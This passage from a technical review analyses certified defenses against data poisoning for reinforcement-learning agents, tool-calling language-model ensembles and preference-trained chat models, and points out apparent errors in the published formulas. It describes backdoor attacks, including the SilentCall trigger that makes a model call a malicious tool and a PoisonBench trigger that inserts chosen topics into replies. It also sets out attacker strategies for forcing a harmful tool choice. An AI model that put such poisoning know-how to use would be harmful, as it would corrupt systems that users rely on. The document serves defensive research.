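The reward bound is calculated from J, which the defender has to estimate. Liu and colleagues do this with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the sampled and true reward distributions. With 500 games and 99.9% confidence, the observed share of games with rewards below any given value is within 8.7 percentage points of the true share.

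This inequality requires 500 independent observations. The games here are not independent, because ten games with the same policy share the same training noise. If that noise produces a bad policy, all ten results will tend to be low. If the game had no randomness and the policy were deterministic, all ten games would be identical, and the sample would contain only 50 independent observations. The margin of error would then be 27.6 percentage points.

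Suppose every Freeway game earned close to 16.6. With 500 independent games, J would be at least about 15.2, and with 50 it would be at least about 12.0. With an ε of 0.5 and the earlier values of b and δ, the certified reward would be 9.2 for 500 games and 7.3 for 50. The true uncertainty probably lies in between, depending on how much the 50 policies differ. A defender could avoid the problem by averaging each policy's ten games and treating the averages as 50 observations, or by training 500 policies and playing one game with each.

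The printed formula for the lower bound on J also adds the margin of error where it should subtract it, so the result could be higher than the true J. This may be only a misprint, but if the code contains the same mistake, the published reward bounds are too high. The action radii would be unaffected because they rely on a different estimate.

### What an average can hide

J is an average over training runs as well as games, so a defender who deploys a single trained policy might get one that performs worse than the certified average, with or without poison. Even a policy with a good average reward may occasionally fail badly, and a bound on the average does not limit how often. The defender could bound the probability of a crash directly with the differential privacy inequality, as in the earlier example, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a certificate.

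*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies lower bounds on a measure of reward that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The attacker distorts the trained agent's observations, so the guarantees do not cover poisoning. Training policies to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially against stronger attacks, but too much caution lowered them.

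*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies which tasks allow an attacker to succeed by changing rewards. It covers linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend linearly on a fixed set of features. The Atari policies that Liu and colleagues trained are neural networks that take the screen image as input, so results for linear models do not directly apply to them.

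## A language model that chooses tools: certifying against one specific wrong choice

A language model can act as an agent by calling tools, which are programs for tasks such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or deleting a file. The model writes the tool's name and the details of the request, and other software carries out the request. Choosing a tool from a fixed list is much like choosing an action in Breakout, so base models can vote on the tool in the same way.

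For many requests, however, several tools would work. If a user asks where tomorrow's meeting is, the agent can look in the calendar or search the user's e-mail, and will probably find the address either way. But deleting the calendar would be a serious mistake. A certificate that counts every change of tool as a failure does not distinguish searching the e-mail from deleting the calendar.

An attacker may also want the model to call one particular tool. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model call a malicious tool when a trigger appears. After poisoned fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters made legitimate tool calls with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 84.8% after benign fine-tuning. Without the trigger, it made the malicious call on only about 1% of prompts. A developer who tested the model on ordinary requests would probably not notice the backdoor.

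### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees for a prompt x. Let f(x) be the output of the current model, and f̃(x) the output after the defender retrains it on altered data. Stability up to k changes means that f̃(x) = f(x) for every dataset within k changes of the current one. Validity up to k changes means that f̃(x) ≠ t for every such dataset, where t is a particular harmful output. If several outputs would be harmful, the defender computes a validity radius (the largest certified k) for each and keeps the smallest.

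If the current output is harmless, stability implies validity, so the validity radius is at least as large as the stability radius, and it can be much larger. Suppose 20 base models vote on how to find the meeting's address.

| | Search calendar | Search e-mail | Search contacts | Delete calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Two changes in favour of e-mail | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
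| Five changes in favour of deletion | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Six changes in favour of deletion | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Two changes may be enough to make the agent search the e-mail instead of the calendar, depending on how the defender breaks ties. Making it delete the calendar takes six changes. The answer is therefore stable against one change, or two if the calendar search wins ties, and valid against five.

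A developer can remove a tool that nobody needs. Validity matters more for tools that are right for some requests and harmful for others, such as deletion. For these tools, the developer has to decide which calls would be harmful for each request.

### The cheapest way to make a target win

Ghitu and Wicker certify validity with a method called Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA). The defender trains and queries the base models as in Levine and Feizi's scheme, and only the calculation on the votes is new. TPA still assumes that changing one example lets the attacker fully control one vote.

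The attacker's best plan is to move one vote at a time from the leading output to the target. In the example, the first four votes come from the calendar search, which leaves the calendar and e-mail searches with 6 votes each and deletion with 4. The attacker then takes one vote from each search, and deletion wins with 6 votes to 5 for each search.

This plan implies a simple test, which is a restatement rather than Ghitu and Wicker's own formula. Let V_c be the votes for each other output c, and v_t the votes for the target. After k changes the target has at most v_t + k votes, so each rival has to fall to v_t + k − 1 or lower. The attacker can manage this if

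sum over all c other than t of max(0, V_c − v_t − k + 1) ≤ k.

The smallest k that satisfies the test is the size of the smallest attack that might succeed, and the certified radius is one less. In the example, k = 5 fails because the left side is 8, which is too large, and k = 6 passes because the left side falls to 6, so the certified radius is 5. If the target wins ties, the test applies without the "+ 1".

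If the votes split 7, 7, 6 and 0, with none for deletion, making deletion win also takes six changes, because all three other choices have to lose votes. The same split has no stability, since one change can decide which of the two leading choices wins.

The certificate still depends on some agreement among the base models. If all 20 chose different harmless tools, an attacker who controlled two votes could make deletion the winning choice.

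Wu and colleagues had already used this calculation in their reward search for reinforcement learning, to list the actions an attacker could force in a given state. So for a single choice, TPA is less new than suggested by its description as the first algorithm to certify against targeted attacks. Ghitu and Wicker turn the calculation into a standalone guarantee and extend it to longer text.

### Two problems with the printed formula

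Ghitu and Wicker calculate the result directly instead of trying one value of k after another. Let s be the number of leading rivals that the attacker has to bring down, V the original votes of the weakest of them, and Φ the target's total once the stronger ones have fallen to V. The formula in their proof is

r = Φ + ⌊(V − Φ + 1) × s / (s + 1)⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For the votes 10, 6, 4 and 0, the attacker has to bring down two rivals, so s = 2, V = 6 and Φ = 4. The result is 4 + 2 = 6, the same as in the test above.

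However, under the theorem, the target cannot win with r or fewer changes. Here it can win with six, so the certified radius should be 5. The error appears only when the division leaves no remainder. For a vote of 500 to 0, the formula rounds 250.5 down to 250, which is correct because 250 changes only produce a tie.

The formula also seems to include votes that the target had from the start. Suppose two harmless tools have 10 and 6 votes and the target has 3. The formula gives 7, the total the target needs to win, but the attacker has to change only 4 votes to reach it. Subtracting the initial 3 gives the right number. Ghitu and Wicker may well do this in their code, since their certificate for several prompts at once does subtract the initial votes.

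### An ensemble of 500 models

Ghitu and Wicker ran their experiment on Toucan, a collection of synthetic agent tasks built around real tools. The tools use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard interface between models and other software. Ghitu and Wicker kept the tasks for the top 150 tools, which left 50,000 training examples, and split these into 500 shards of 100 examples each.

On each shard they fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In one version they adapted all 16 layers, and in another only the last three. Training and deploying 500 models this way took less than two hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

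The table compares both versions with the original model, which was not fine-tuned on these tasks ("zero-shot"). Accuracy is the share of test prompts for which the model or ensemble called the correct tool.

| Model | Median radius | Accuracy | Time per response on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, zero-shot | none | 40% | 0.3 s |
| 500 models, all layers adapted | 249 | 67% | 150 s |
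| 500 models, last three layers adapted | 163 | 54% | about 25 s |

A radius of 249 is the highest possible with 500 shards if ties count against the defender. So on at least half of the test prompts, all or almost all of the 500 models chose the same tool, even though each was trained on only 100 examples.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the shared pretrained model, and the certificate doesn't cover poison in that model's training data. Fine-tuning seems to have contributed too, since the models with only three adapted layers stayed closer to the pretrained model but agreed less. A radius of 163 corresponds to a vote of about 414 to 86 if only two tools receive votes.

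If the code did not subtract the target's initial votes, the reported radii would be too high whenever the runner-up had votes. The corrected value of the 249 median would still be at least 246, because a median that high requires nearly unanimous votes. But the 163 could be well above the true value.

The budget of 249 is 0.5% of the training examples. If a hash assigns examples to shards, as Levine and Feizi propose, the certificate covers 249 insertions or deletions but only 124 replacements. The budget is close to the 250 poisoned documents in the 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, but those were pretraining documents, which this certificate does not cover.

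The same study also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to the tool-calling case. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they varied the amount of clean data, the attack's success changed little and depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For fine-tuning too, then, the count of 249 is probably more informative than the percentage of 0.5%.

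### Certified and wrong

Without any attack, the vote chose the wrong tool for a third of the test prompts. Some of these wrong choices may still have a radius of 249, since a certificate does not show that an answer is right.

Ghitu and Wicker report radius and accuracy separately and give no figure for certified accuracy, the share of prompts with both a correct answer and a radius of at least a given size. At least 50% of the prompts have a radius of 249 or more, and 67% have a correct answer, so at least 17% must have both. The true share is probably much higher, since models usually agree more on easy requests.

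The zero-shot comparison shows that fine-tuning each model on 100 examples and taking a vote is better than no fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the defender loses by splitting the data. The natural comparison for that would be one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples.

The experiment also seems to measure only which tool the agent calls. An attacker could still do harm with the correct tool, for example by making the agent send an e-mail to the wrong address. Certifying the address too would require a guarantee for a sequence of tokens, and base models that agree on a tool may still write different details.

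### When every other tool counts as harmful

In the meeting example, validity was stronger than stability because only one tool was harmful. In the experiment, Ghitu and Wicker counted every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful. They therefore didn't have to decide which of the 150 tools would be dangerous for each prompt, but this choice removes most of the difference between the two guarantees.

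Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that if any change of winner counts as a success, an attacker only has to get one rival past the current winner. If the attacker tries to promote tool B over tool A but tool C ends up ahead of both, the winner has still changed, so promoting C can't be harder than promoting B. The other rivals therefore don't make the attack harder, and the calculation reduces to the ordinary margin condition.

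The remaining difference concerns outputs that are not valid tool calls. If poisoning made the model write nonsense instead of calling a tool, stability would fail but validity would not. This could matter for a poorly trained model, but it changes almost nothing when the vote for one tool is nearly unanimous.

The reported radii are therefore best read as stability radii. A test against one dangerous tool per prompt would better show the advantage of validity. If two harmless tools receive 414 and 86 votes, stability holds up to 163 changes, but an attacker would need 208 to make the model choose a third tool that had no votes. For a unanimous vote the two radii are the same, because the smallest attack in both cases is to take half the votes from the only tool that has any.

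### The cost of running every model

Running the 500 models one after another on one GPU takes 150 seconds, at 0.3 seconds each. An agent that needs ten tool calls would spend 25 minutes choosing tools. Ghitu and Wicker point out that running all the models in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds. But the total amount of computing would stay the same, and a company with many users would have to pay for it on every request.

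Adapting only the last three layers is about six times faster, probably because the first 13 layers are identical in all 500 models, so the computer can run them once per prompt and share the result. This reduces the work from 8,000 layers to 1,513, a factor of 5.3, which is close to the reported speed-up. Adapting only three layers also lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points and the median radius by about a third.

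The defender could also use fewer shards. With 100, a response would take about 30 seconds and each model would learn from 500 examples, which should make it more accurate. But the radius could then be at most 49.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* suggests that this trade-off does not come from voting alone. It conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no defense can stay accurate when more than roughly N/n of the N training examples are poisoned. The paper proves this for several simple cases. The limit is only up to a constant factor, so it is not exact for a particular dataset. With 50,000 examples and a learner that needs 100, N/n is 500, about twice the vote's upper limit.

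If the conjecture is right, a defender who wants to withstand far more poison needs more data, or a model that can learn the task from fewer examples. A model that learned about tools during pretraining may need fewer, which would help explain why 100 examples were enough for a nearly unanimous vote here. It is less clear that 100 are enough for accurate predictions, since the vote was right only two thirds of the time.

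### When one changed label does not control a vote

EnsembleCert, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method for defending against attackers who can change only labels, can work with far fewer shards. It calculates how many label changes are needed to change each base model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough.

Suppose five base models choose between A and B, and the vote is 4 to 1 for A. Counting votes alone gives a certified radius of 1, because an attacker with two changes might switch two models to B and make B win 3 to 2. Now suppose that switching the four models that chose A would take 9, 12, 15 and 20 label changes respectively. The attacker still has to switch two of them, which takes at least 9 + 12 = 21 changes, so the certified radius is 20.

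Trying every combination would take far too long with many shards and classes. But the attacker needs only one rival to overtake the winner, so EnsembleCert can consider each rival separately. For each one, the search is a version of the knapsack problem, which here means finding the items with the smallest total weight whose combined value reaches a required total. The items are changed votes, and the required total is the lead that the attacker has to overcome. This can be solved exactly in time that grows with the square of the number of shards.

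It is harder to find how much poisoning it takes to change each base model's choice. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model that compares a new input with each training example. In the simplest version, with two classes and a suitable limit on the influence of individual examples, each training label either adds a fixed amount to a score or subtracts it. The amount depends on how similar the training example is to the new input, and the sign of the score decides the class.

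The best attack is then to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, the score is their sum, 9. Flipping the first label changes its contribution from 4 to −4, which lowers the score to 1. Flipping the second lowers it to −5, so the attacker needs two flips to change the prediction. For more than two classes, finding the exact number of flips needed to change each vote is NP-hard, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds that are nearly equal in their experiments.

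The table gives their results for one type of base model, trained with strong regularization, which limits how closely the model fits its training data. The median is the number of label changes that at least half of the correctly classified images can withstand.

| Dataset | Few shards | Median | Many shards | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

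With ten shards, counting votes can certify at most five changes. EnsembleCert raises this to 219 because each model is trained on 5,000 images, which makes its vote hard to change. The advantage shrinks as the number of shards grows, and eventually both methods give the same result. This is because a model trained on a handful of examples may change its vote after one false label, which is the worst case that the standard proof assumes.

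These comparisons hold the type of base model fixed. Levine and Feizi's experiments used ordinary networks and 1,000 shards, and the label-only defense reached a median of 392 on CIFAR-10, well above 219. EnsembleCert's result is impressive mainly because it needs so few models.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested single models trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, one model still had some certified accuracy after 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the labels. On a task with only the digits 1 and 7, a single model kept a certified accuracy close to 80% at a budget where their best ensemble had fallen to zero. They ask whether splitting the data makes a robust model stronger or only makes a guarantee easier to prove.

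A similar calculation for tool-calling models could save a good deal of computing. Here, a label change would mean attaching the wrong tool to an existing request. If it took at least five label changes to alter any base model's choice, a unanimous vote of 100 models would withstand at least 249. That would match the median radius of the 500-model ensemble while needing a fifth of the computing to run, and each model would have five times as much training data.

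Such a guarantee would not cover an attacker who can add new requests, and nobody seems to have a practical way to compute how much poisoning it would take to make a fine-tuned language model choose a particular wrong tool. Infinitely wide networks only approximate real ones. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can also use an existing method for finite networks, which tracks how far poison could move each weight during training. They report that its bounds become useless after a few training steps, especially with several classes, and that researchers have tried it only on small networks. A model that chooses among 150 tools is much harder to certify.

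## A chat model trained on preferences: certifying a sequence of tokens

A tool call involves one main decision, but a chat model makes a new decision for every token of its reply. At each step, it reads the prompt and the tokens written so far (the prefix), gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one and adds it to the prefix. An ensemble can write the same way if its base models vote on each token and the winning token is added to a shared prefix. Every base model then continues from that prefix, even if it voted for a different token.

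### Why each token depends on the ones before it

In an example adapted from Ghitu and Wicker, an ensemble of 20 models answers a chemistry question with "Add 2.3 g of copper sulfate". After "Add", 18 models vote for "2.3" and two for "2.2". This margin of 16 votes seems to certify the quantity against seven changes.

But "Add" may have beaten "Pipette" by only 11 votes to 9, in which case one or two changed votes could reverse the first word. All 20 models, even those trained on clean shards, would then continue from a different prefix and might vote for 2.2 g. The 18 to 2 vote applies only after "Add", so it gives no guarantee if the first word can change.

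Induction solves this problem. Suppose the defender computes the margin at every position in the reply, and each margin is large enough to tolerate k changes. For the first token, every base model receives only the prompt, so the usual proof applies and the token cannot change. All the base models therefore start the second vote from the same prefix as they would without the changes. Those with unaltered shards cast the same votes, so the second token cannot change either. The same argument applies to each later token.

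The radius for a whole passage is therefore the smallest radius of any token in it. If five tokens have radii of 7, 4, 9, 2 and 8, the first three are certified against four changes and all five against two. The certified length for a budget of k is the number of tokens before the first one whose radius is below k. Here it is three for k = 4 and one for k = 5.

Ghitu and Wicker state this rule, but their printed proof shows only that an attacker can succeed by attacking the weakest token. The induction completes the proof by showing that no smaller attack works.

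Wu and colleagues used the same reasoning for episodes in which every action is stable. Text is easier because adding a token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix, so the defender needs no simulator and doesn't have to consider chance events. However, Ghitu and Wicker have no counterpart to the search that bounds the reward after an action changes. One weak token ends the stability guarantee, even if every continuation would be harmless.

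Validity, the guarantee against a specified harmful output, works differently over several tokens because the attacker has to win the vote at every position to produce a particular harmful sentence. If one of its tokens has a validity radius of 6, no attack with six changes can produce the sentence, however weak the other positions are. The largest radius would be a correct certificate for the complete sentence. Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest one here too, which is safe but often much lower than necessary, because it also protects against an attacker who only has to continue a harmful sentence that has already begun.

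### Sampling with a fixed seed

Chat models usually pick the next token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, a base model might change its vote without any attack, which would invalidate the proof just as random training would.

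The defender can keep the sampling if each base model's random draws are reproducible. For example, the seed for each vote could depend on the shard number, the prompt and the position in the reply. A single stream of random numbers shared by all the models would be unsafe, because a poisoned model that drew more numbers than before would change the draws of every model after it.

Ghitu and Wicker used temperatures of 0.25 for stability and 0.15 for validity, but did not describe how they set the seeds. Even with fixed seeds, a certificate covers only the reply drawn with those seeds. Another reply to the same prompt needs a new certificate.

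### Voting on whole phrases

Voting on every token is slow because no base model can continue until all the others have voted. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also let each base model generate several tokens on its own, and the models then vote on the complete phrase. The margin condition applies as before, with phrases in place of labels. The winning phrase is appended to the prefix, and the induction continues phrase by phrase.

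The drawback is that near-identical phrases count as different votes. Suppose 20 models answer a question about a bee sting, and each word is one token.

| Phrase | Votes |
|---|---|
| Wash the area with soap | 7 |
| Wash the sting with soap | 5 |
| Clean the area with soap | 5 |
| First wash the area gently | 3 |

All 20 models give almost the same advice, but the margin is only 2, which certifies no changes if ties count against the defender. In a vote on the first word alone, "Wash" would get 12 votes and "Clean" 5, which certifies three changes. The models that voted for "Clean" or "First" would then continue from "Wash" and could vote with the majority on the remaining words.

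Phrase voting can also give a larger radius, and it can change the reply. Suppose eight models write the same refusal, and the other 12 begin with "You" but split evenly among four continuations. If the ensemble votes by word, "You" wins the first vote by 12 to 8, which certifies one change. If it votes by phrase, the refusal wins with eight votes to three for each alternative, which certifies two changes.

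Ghitu and Wicker recommend certifying phrases of about 5 to 20 tokens. Each model may word a complete reply slightly differently, which would leave little or no margin.

### A second round for the losing voters

A model that votes for neither of the two leading tokens may still score one of them much higher than the other. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses this information in a second round of voting. In the first round, each base model votes for the option it scores highest, and the two options with the most votes advance. In the second, every model votes for whichever of these two it scored higher.

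Suppose the first-round votes for the opening word are 9 for "I", 6 for "You", 3 for "To" and 2 for "Sure". The margin of 3 certifies one change. If four of the five models that chose "To" or "Sure" prefer "I" to "You", then "I" wins the second round by 13 to 7, a margin that covers two changes.

The certificate also has to cover attacks on the first round. An attacker could try to push "I" out of the top two, which requires two other words to catch up with it. This takes at least three changes, each moving a vote from "I" to "To". The attacker could instead replace "You" with an opponent that does better against "I". Two changes are enough to replace "You" with "To", but this wouldn't help if "I" would beat "To" easily, say by 15 to 5. The smallest successful attack therefore needs three changes, and the certified radius is 2.

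Rezaei and colleagues added the run-off to an existing partition scheme and improved certified accuracy on image datasets by up to 4.79 percentage points. The run-off should help more with text, where votes can be split among far more options.

### Stability after preference training

Ghitu and Wicker tested these methods on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of human preferences. Each example is a conversation with two possible final replies, one of which a person preferred. Developers use such pairs to make a model more helpful or less harmful. In the classic approach, they train a second model to predict people's preferences and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Ghitu and Wicker used a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model directly to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

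The experiments split the preference pairs into 20 shards and trained 20 copies each of OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B, which have about one, two and four billion parameters. The guarantee counts each inserted or deleted pair as one change. As in the earlier cases, it does not cover poison in the pretraining data.

The table shows the share of prompts whose first token is certified as stable and the average certified length in tokens.

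| Model | Vote | First token, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 | Length, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | One round | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | One round | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | One round | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
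| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |

The first token matters because it often decides whether a model refuses. Ghitu and Wicker note that many attacks on deployed models change the start of a reply from "Sorry" to "Sure". However, certifying the first token does not certify the rest of the reply. With one round of voting and k = 9, almost half of OLMo's first tokens are stable, but the average stable length across all replies is 0.50 tokens, so replies with a stable first token are stable for only about 1.1 tokens on average.

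With 20 shards, a one-round certificate for k = 9 requires all the base models to agree, or all but one if ties break in their favor. The models can agree on an opening word such as "I", but they rarely agree on the next word as well. Even at k = 1, the run-off certifies only about eight tokens, which is shorter than many sentences.

The 100% figures for the run-off may reflect an off-by-one error. Rezaei and colleagues define their certificate as the smallest number of changes that might succeed, which is one more than the certified radius. If Ghitu and Wicker used this number as the radius, every token would pass at k = 1, and the figures for k = 5 would belong to k = 4. But every reply would then be certified in full at k = 1, so the average reply would have only about eight tokens. That seems short for a chat model, so the mistake is only a possibility.

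It is also unclear how the base models voted. The main text describes a vote on each token in turn, but according to an appendix, each base model generated its reply only once for the stability tests, and the program stored it. If so, each model voted from its own prefix instead of a shared one. The certificates would still be correct, and the prefix problem would disappear, because no vote would depend on an earlier result. But the winning tokens might not form a sensible sentence. Models that wrote "Wash the area" and "First wash the area" would disagree at every position, although they give the same advice. Step-by-step voting might therefore certify longer passages than the table shows.

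The same appendix reports votes on five-token phrases for OLMo and Gemma. The first two phrases were about as stable as in the token-by-token results, while the third to fifth were much more stable. Ghitu and Wicker found that many replies had turned into stock refusals by then, and that training each base model on little data strengthened this effect. Under the shared-prefix rule, a stable late phrase doesn't extend the certified length, since the less stable phrases before it can still change.

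Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which they used for tool calls, is much more secure than preference training. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the tool-calling test used 500 shards and a choice among 150 tools, while the chat test used 20 shards and open-ended replies. A fair comparison would train the same models on the same task with both methods.

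### Validity against one harmful reply

To test validity, Ghitu and Wicker needed a harmful reply for each prompt. They describe each HH-RLHF pair as one helpful but possibly unsafe reply and one harmless reply, and they used the possibly unsafe reply as the target to avoid. They gave the ensemble the opening tokens of this reply and calculated whether an attacker could force the next one. The validity length is the average number of tokens before the first one an attacker could force.

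In the table, "separate" means the attacker can use the whole budget on each prompt, and "collective" means one attack has to work on a group of 100 prompts.

| Model | Certificate | First token, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 | Length, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Separate | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% | 20.78 | 19.34 | 9.21 |
| OLMo-1B | Collective | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 26.13 | 24.96 | 22.85 |
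| Gemma2-2B | Separate | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% | 20.49 | 18.45 | 8.19 |
| Gemma2-2B | Collective | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 25.56 | 24.25 | 21.52 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Separate | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% | 25.43 | 21.84 | 8.56 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Collective | 100% | 100% | 92.6% | 26.64 | 24.91 | 21.16 |

As expected, the separate certificates are much longer than those for stability, but each excludes only one wording. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of a reply that tells someone to mix bleach with ammonia. Proving that an attacker cannot make the model give this reply doesn't rule out "Combine ammonia and bleach in a spray bottle". An attacker who wants any dangerous reply can choose whichever wording needs the fewest changes, and the test did not include a search for that wording.

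Some of the target replies may not be harmful. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes HH-RLHF as a dataset of paired replies in which one is more helpful or less harmful than the other. If a pair differs only in helpfulness, both replies may be safe.

The 100% figures for the first token are surprising too. Harmful and harmless replies can easily begin with the same word, such as "I". If the ensemble's own reply already starts with the target token, the attacker doesn't need to change anything, and validity fails for every budget. Ghitu and Wicker may have left out such prompts. Or the code may have counted the target's existing votes as votes the attacker still had to win, as their printed formula for tool calls seems to do. A harmful token with many votes would then look very safe.

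### One attack on many prompts

The collective figures rely on the attacker having to choose which shards to poison before training, when the best choice for one prompt may be useless for another. In the following example, six base models vote on the first word of each of two replies, and "I" wins ties.

| Base model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | I | I | I | You | You | To |
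| Prompt B | You | You | To | I | I | I |

"I" wins both votes by 3 to 2, so neither word is certified against one change. Poisoning model 1, 2 or 3 can change the reply to prompt A, and poisoning model 4, 5 or 6 can change the reply to prompt B. No single model can change both replies, so at least one stays the same after one change.

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into an optimisation problem for classifiers. A program searches for the choice of poisoned examples that changes the most predictions, and the defender subtracts the number of changed predictions from the total. The exact problem is NP-hard, so they also divide large test sets into smaller groups, solve each one separately and add the results, which gives a weaker but still correct guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker adapted the method to stability and validity.

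The version of the problem in their February 2026 preprint seems to contain two reversals. The attacker gains nothing by corrupting a base model that already votes for the attacker's preferred token, and the proof reflects this, but the printed formula lets the attacker exploit only these models. The formula also maximises the share of prompts whose replies change, while the theorem presents the result as the share whose replies stay the same. If an attack could change 5 replies out of 100, the formula would give 5%, but the guarantee should be 95%.

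Correcting these reversals would not be enough to guarantee stability, because the formula checks only whether the runner-up can win. Suppose 12 models cast 5 votes for "I", 4 for "You" and 3 for "To", and an attacker has poisoned three of the models that chose "You" because their shards matter for other prompts. If these three switch to "To", it wins 6 to 5. The formula still counts this prompt as unchanged, because the poisoned models already voted for "You" and cannot add to its total. Chen and colleagues avoid this error by checking every rival.

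The reported gains in stability are modest. Compared with one-round voting, the collective certificate raised the share of stable first tokens at k = 5 from 70.2% to 71.6% for OLMo and from 45.2% to 54.4% for Gemma. At k = 9, its share was slightly lower than the separate certificate's for Gemma and Qwen, which should be impossible if both were tested on the same prompts. Only the collective percentages fit totals of 700 or 800 prompts, so the two tests probably used different prompts.

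The gains for validity are much larger, and they are hard to reconcile with the separate results. For Gemma, 34% of first tokens have no separate certificate against seven changes, so poisoning seven well-chosen shards could be enough to force the harmful token. Poisoning nine of the 20 shards at random would usually work on these prompts too. For example, if 13 models vote for one harmless token and the other seven each vote for a different one, nine random shards are enough about 90% of the time. Splits less favourable to the attacker still give better than even odds of success.

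Some choice of nine shards should therefore force the harmful token on at least 17% of Gemma's prompts, but according to the collective certificate, no attack can exceed 4.5%. The reversed condition could explain this discrepancy if it is also in the code for validity. Few base models vote for the harmful token at the start, so the program would find hardly any model for the attacker to exploit and would return figures close to 100%. Until someone checks the code, the separate figures are safer to use.

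Even a correct collective certificate does not guarantee safety for an individual user. If 99 of 100 replies are safe, the certificate does not identify the other one, and an attacker who cares about a single prompt can use the whole budget on it. Against that attacker, the relevant figure for OLMo at k = 9 is 54.8% rather than 99.0%.

Ghitu and Wicker also present the method as a guarantee for conversations. If a user receives dangerous advice and asks "Are you sure?", they count the attack as successful only if the model repeats the advice. But the first answer may already have caused harm. The prefix problem also arises here, because the second prompt contains the first reply. If that reply changes, the base models all receive a new prompt, and their votes on the old one no longer apply. The optimisation problem treats the prompts as fixed, so it suits a batch of separate questions better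 than successive turns of one conversation.

### An attack on 10% of the preference pairs

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the ensemble against a real attack from Fu and colleagues. The attacker adds the trigger "What do you think?" to some prompts and uses another language model to insert a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration, into the preferred reply. They measure attack success as how much more often a model trained on the poisoned data mentions that name or topic after the trigger than a model trained on clean data does.

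Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF for this attack and found that its effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoned share. The Tesla version had little effect on OLMo-1B, with an attack success of 0.83%. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10%, which had a much larger effect on the same model. The table compares a single model trained on all the data with an ensemble of 20 that votes on each token, both at a temperature of 0.8.

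| Model | Immigration, single → ensemble | Trump, single → ensemble | Starbucks, single → ensemble | Tesla, single → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 15.7% → 0.0% | 47.0% → 1.9% | 37.1% → 3.0% | 48.9% → 5.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | 3.3% → 0.4% | 5.9% → 1.6% | 8.4% → 0.9% | 13.3% → 1.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 40.5% → 2.9% | 32.3% → 1.5% | 11.9% → 0.2% | 31.1% → 1.9% |

The ensemble also did better in every comparison at a temperature of 0.25, but the certificates don't guarantee any of these results. Voting certificates can cover inputs that contain a trigger, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, but only up to a certain number of changes to the training data. With 20 shards, that number is at most nine. HH-RLHF has more than 100,000 pairs, so the attack altered over 10,000 of them and reached every shard.

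The base models also had much less training: Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 base models for 250, so that total compute was the same. In both cases, the learning rate rose gradually over the first 100 steps, which was 2% of the single model's training but 40% of each base model's. The base models may simply have learned less from the preference data, including the backdoor. Training one model on all the data for 250 steps would show how much of the improvement comes from voting.

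The vote could also hide a backdoor learned by the base models. Twenty poisoned models might all tend to mention Tesla, but at different points in the reply, so the name would seldom win the vote for any one token. This would help against the attack, but it could also remove rare words that belong in a good answer. Ghitu and Wicker do not report how helpful the ensemble's replies are, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown.

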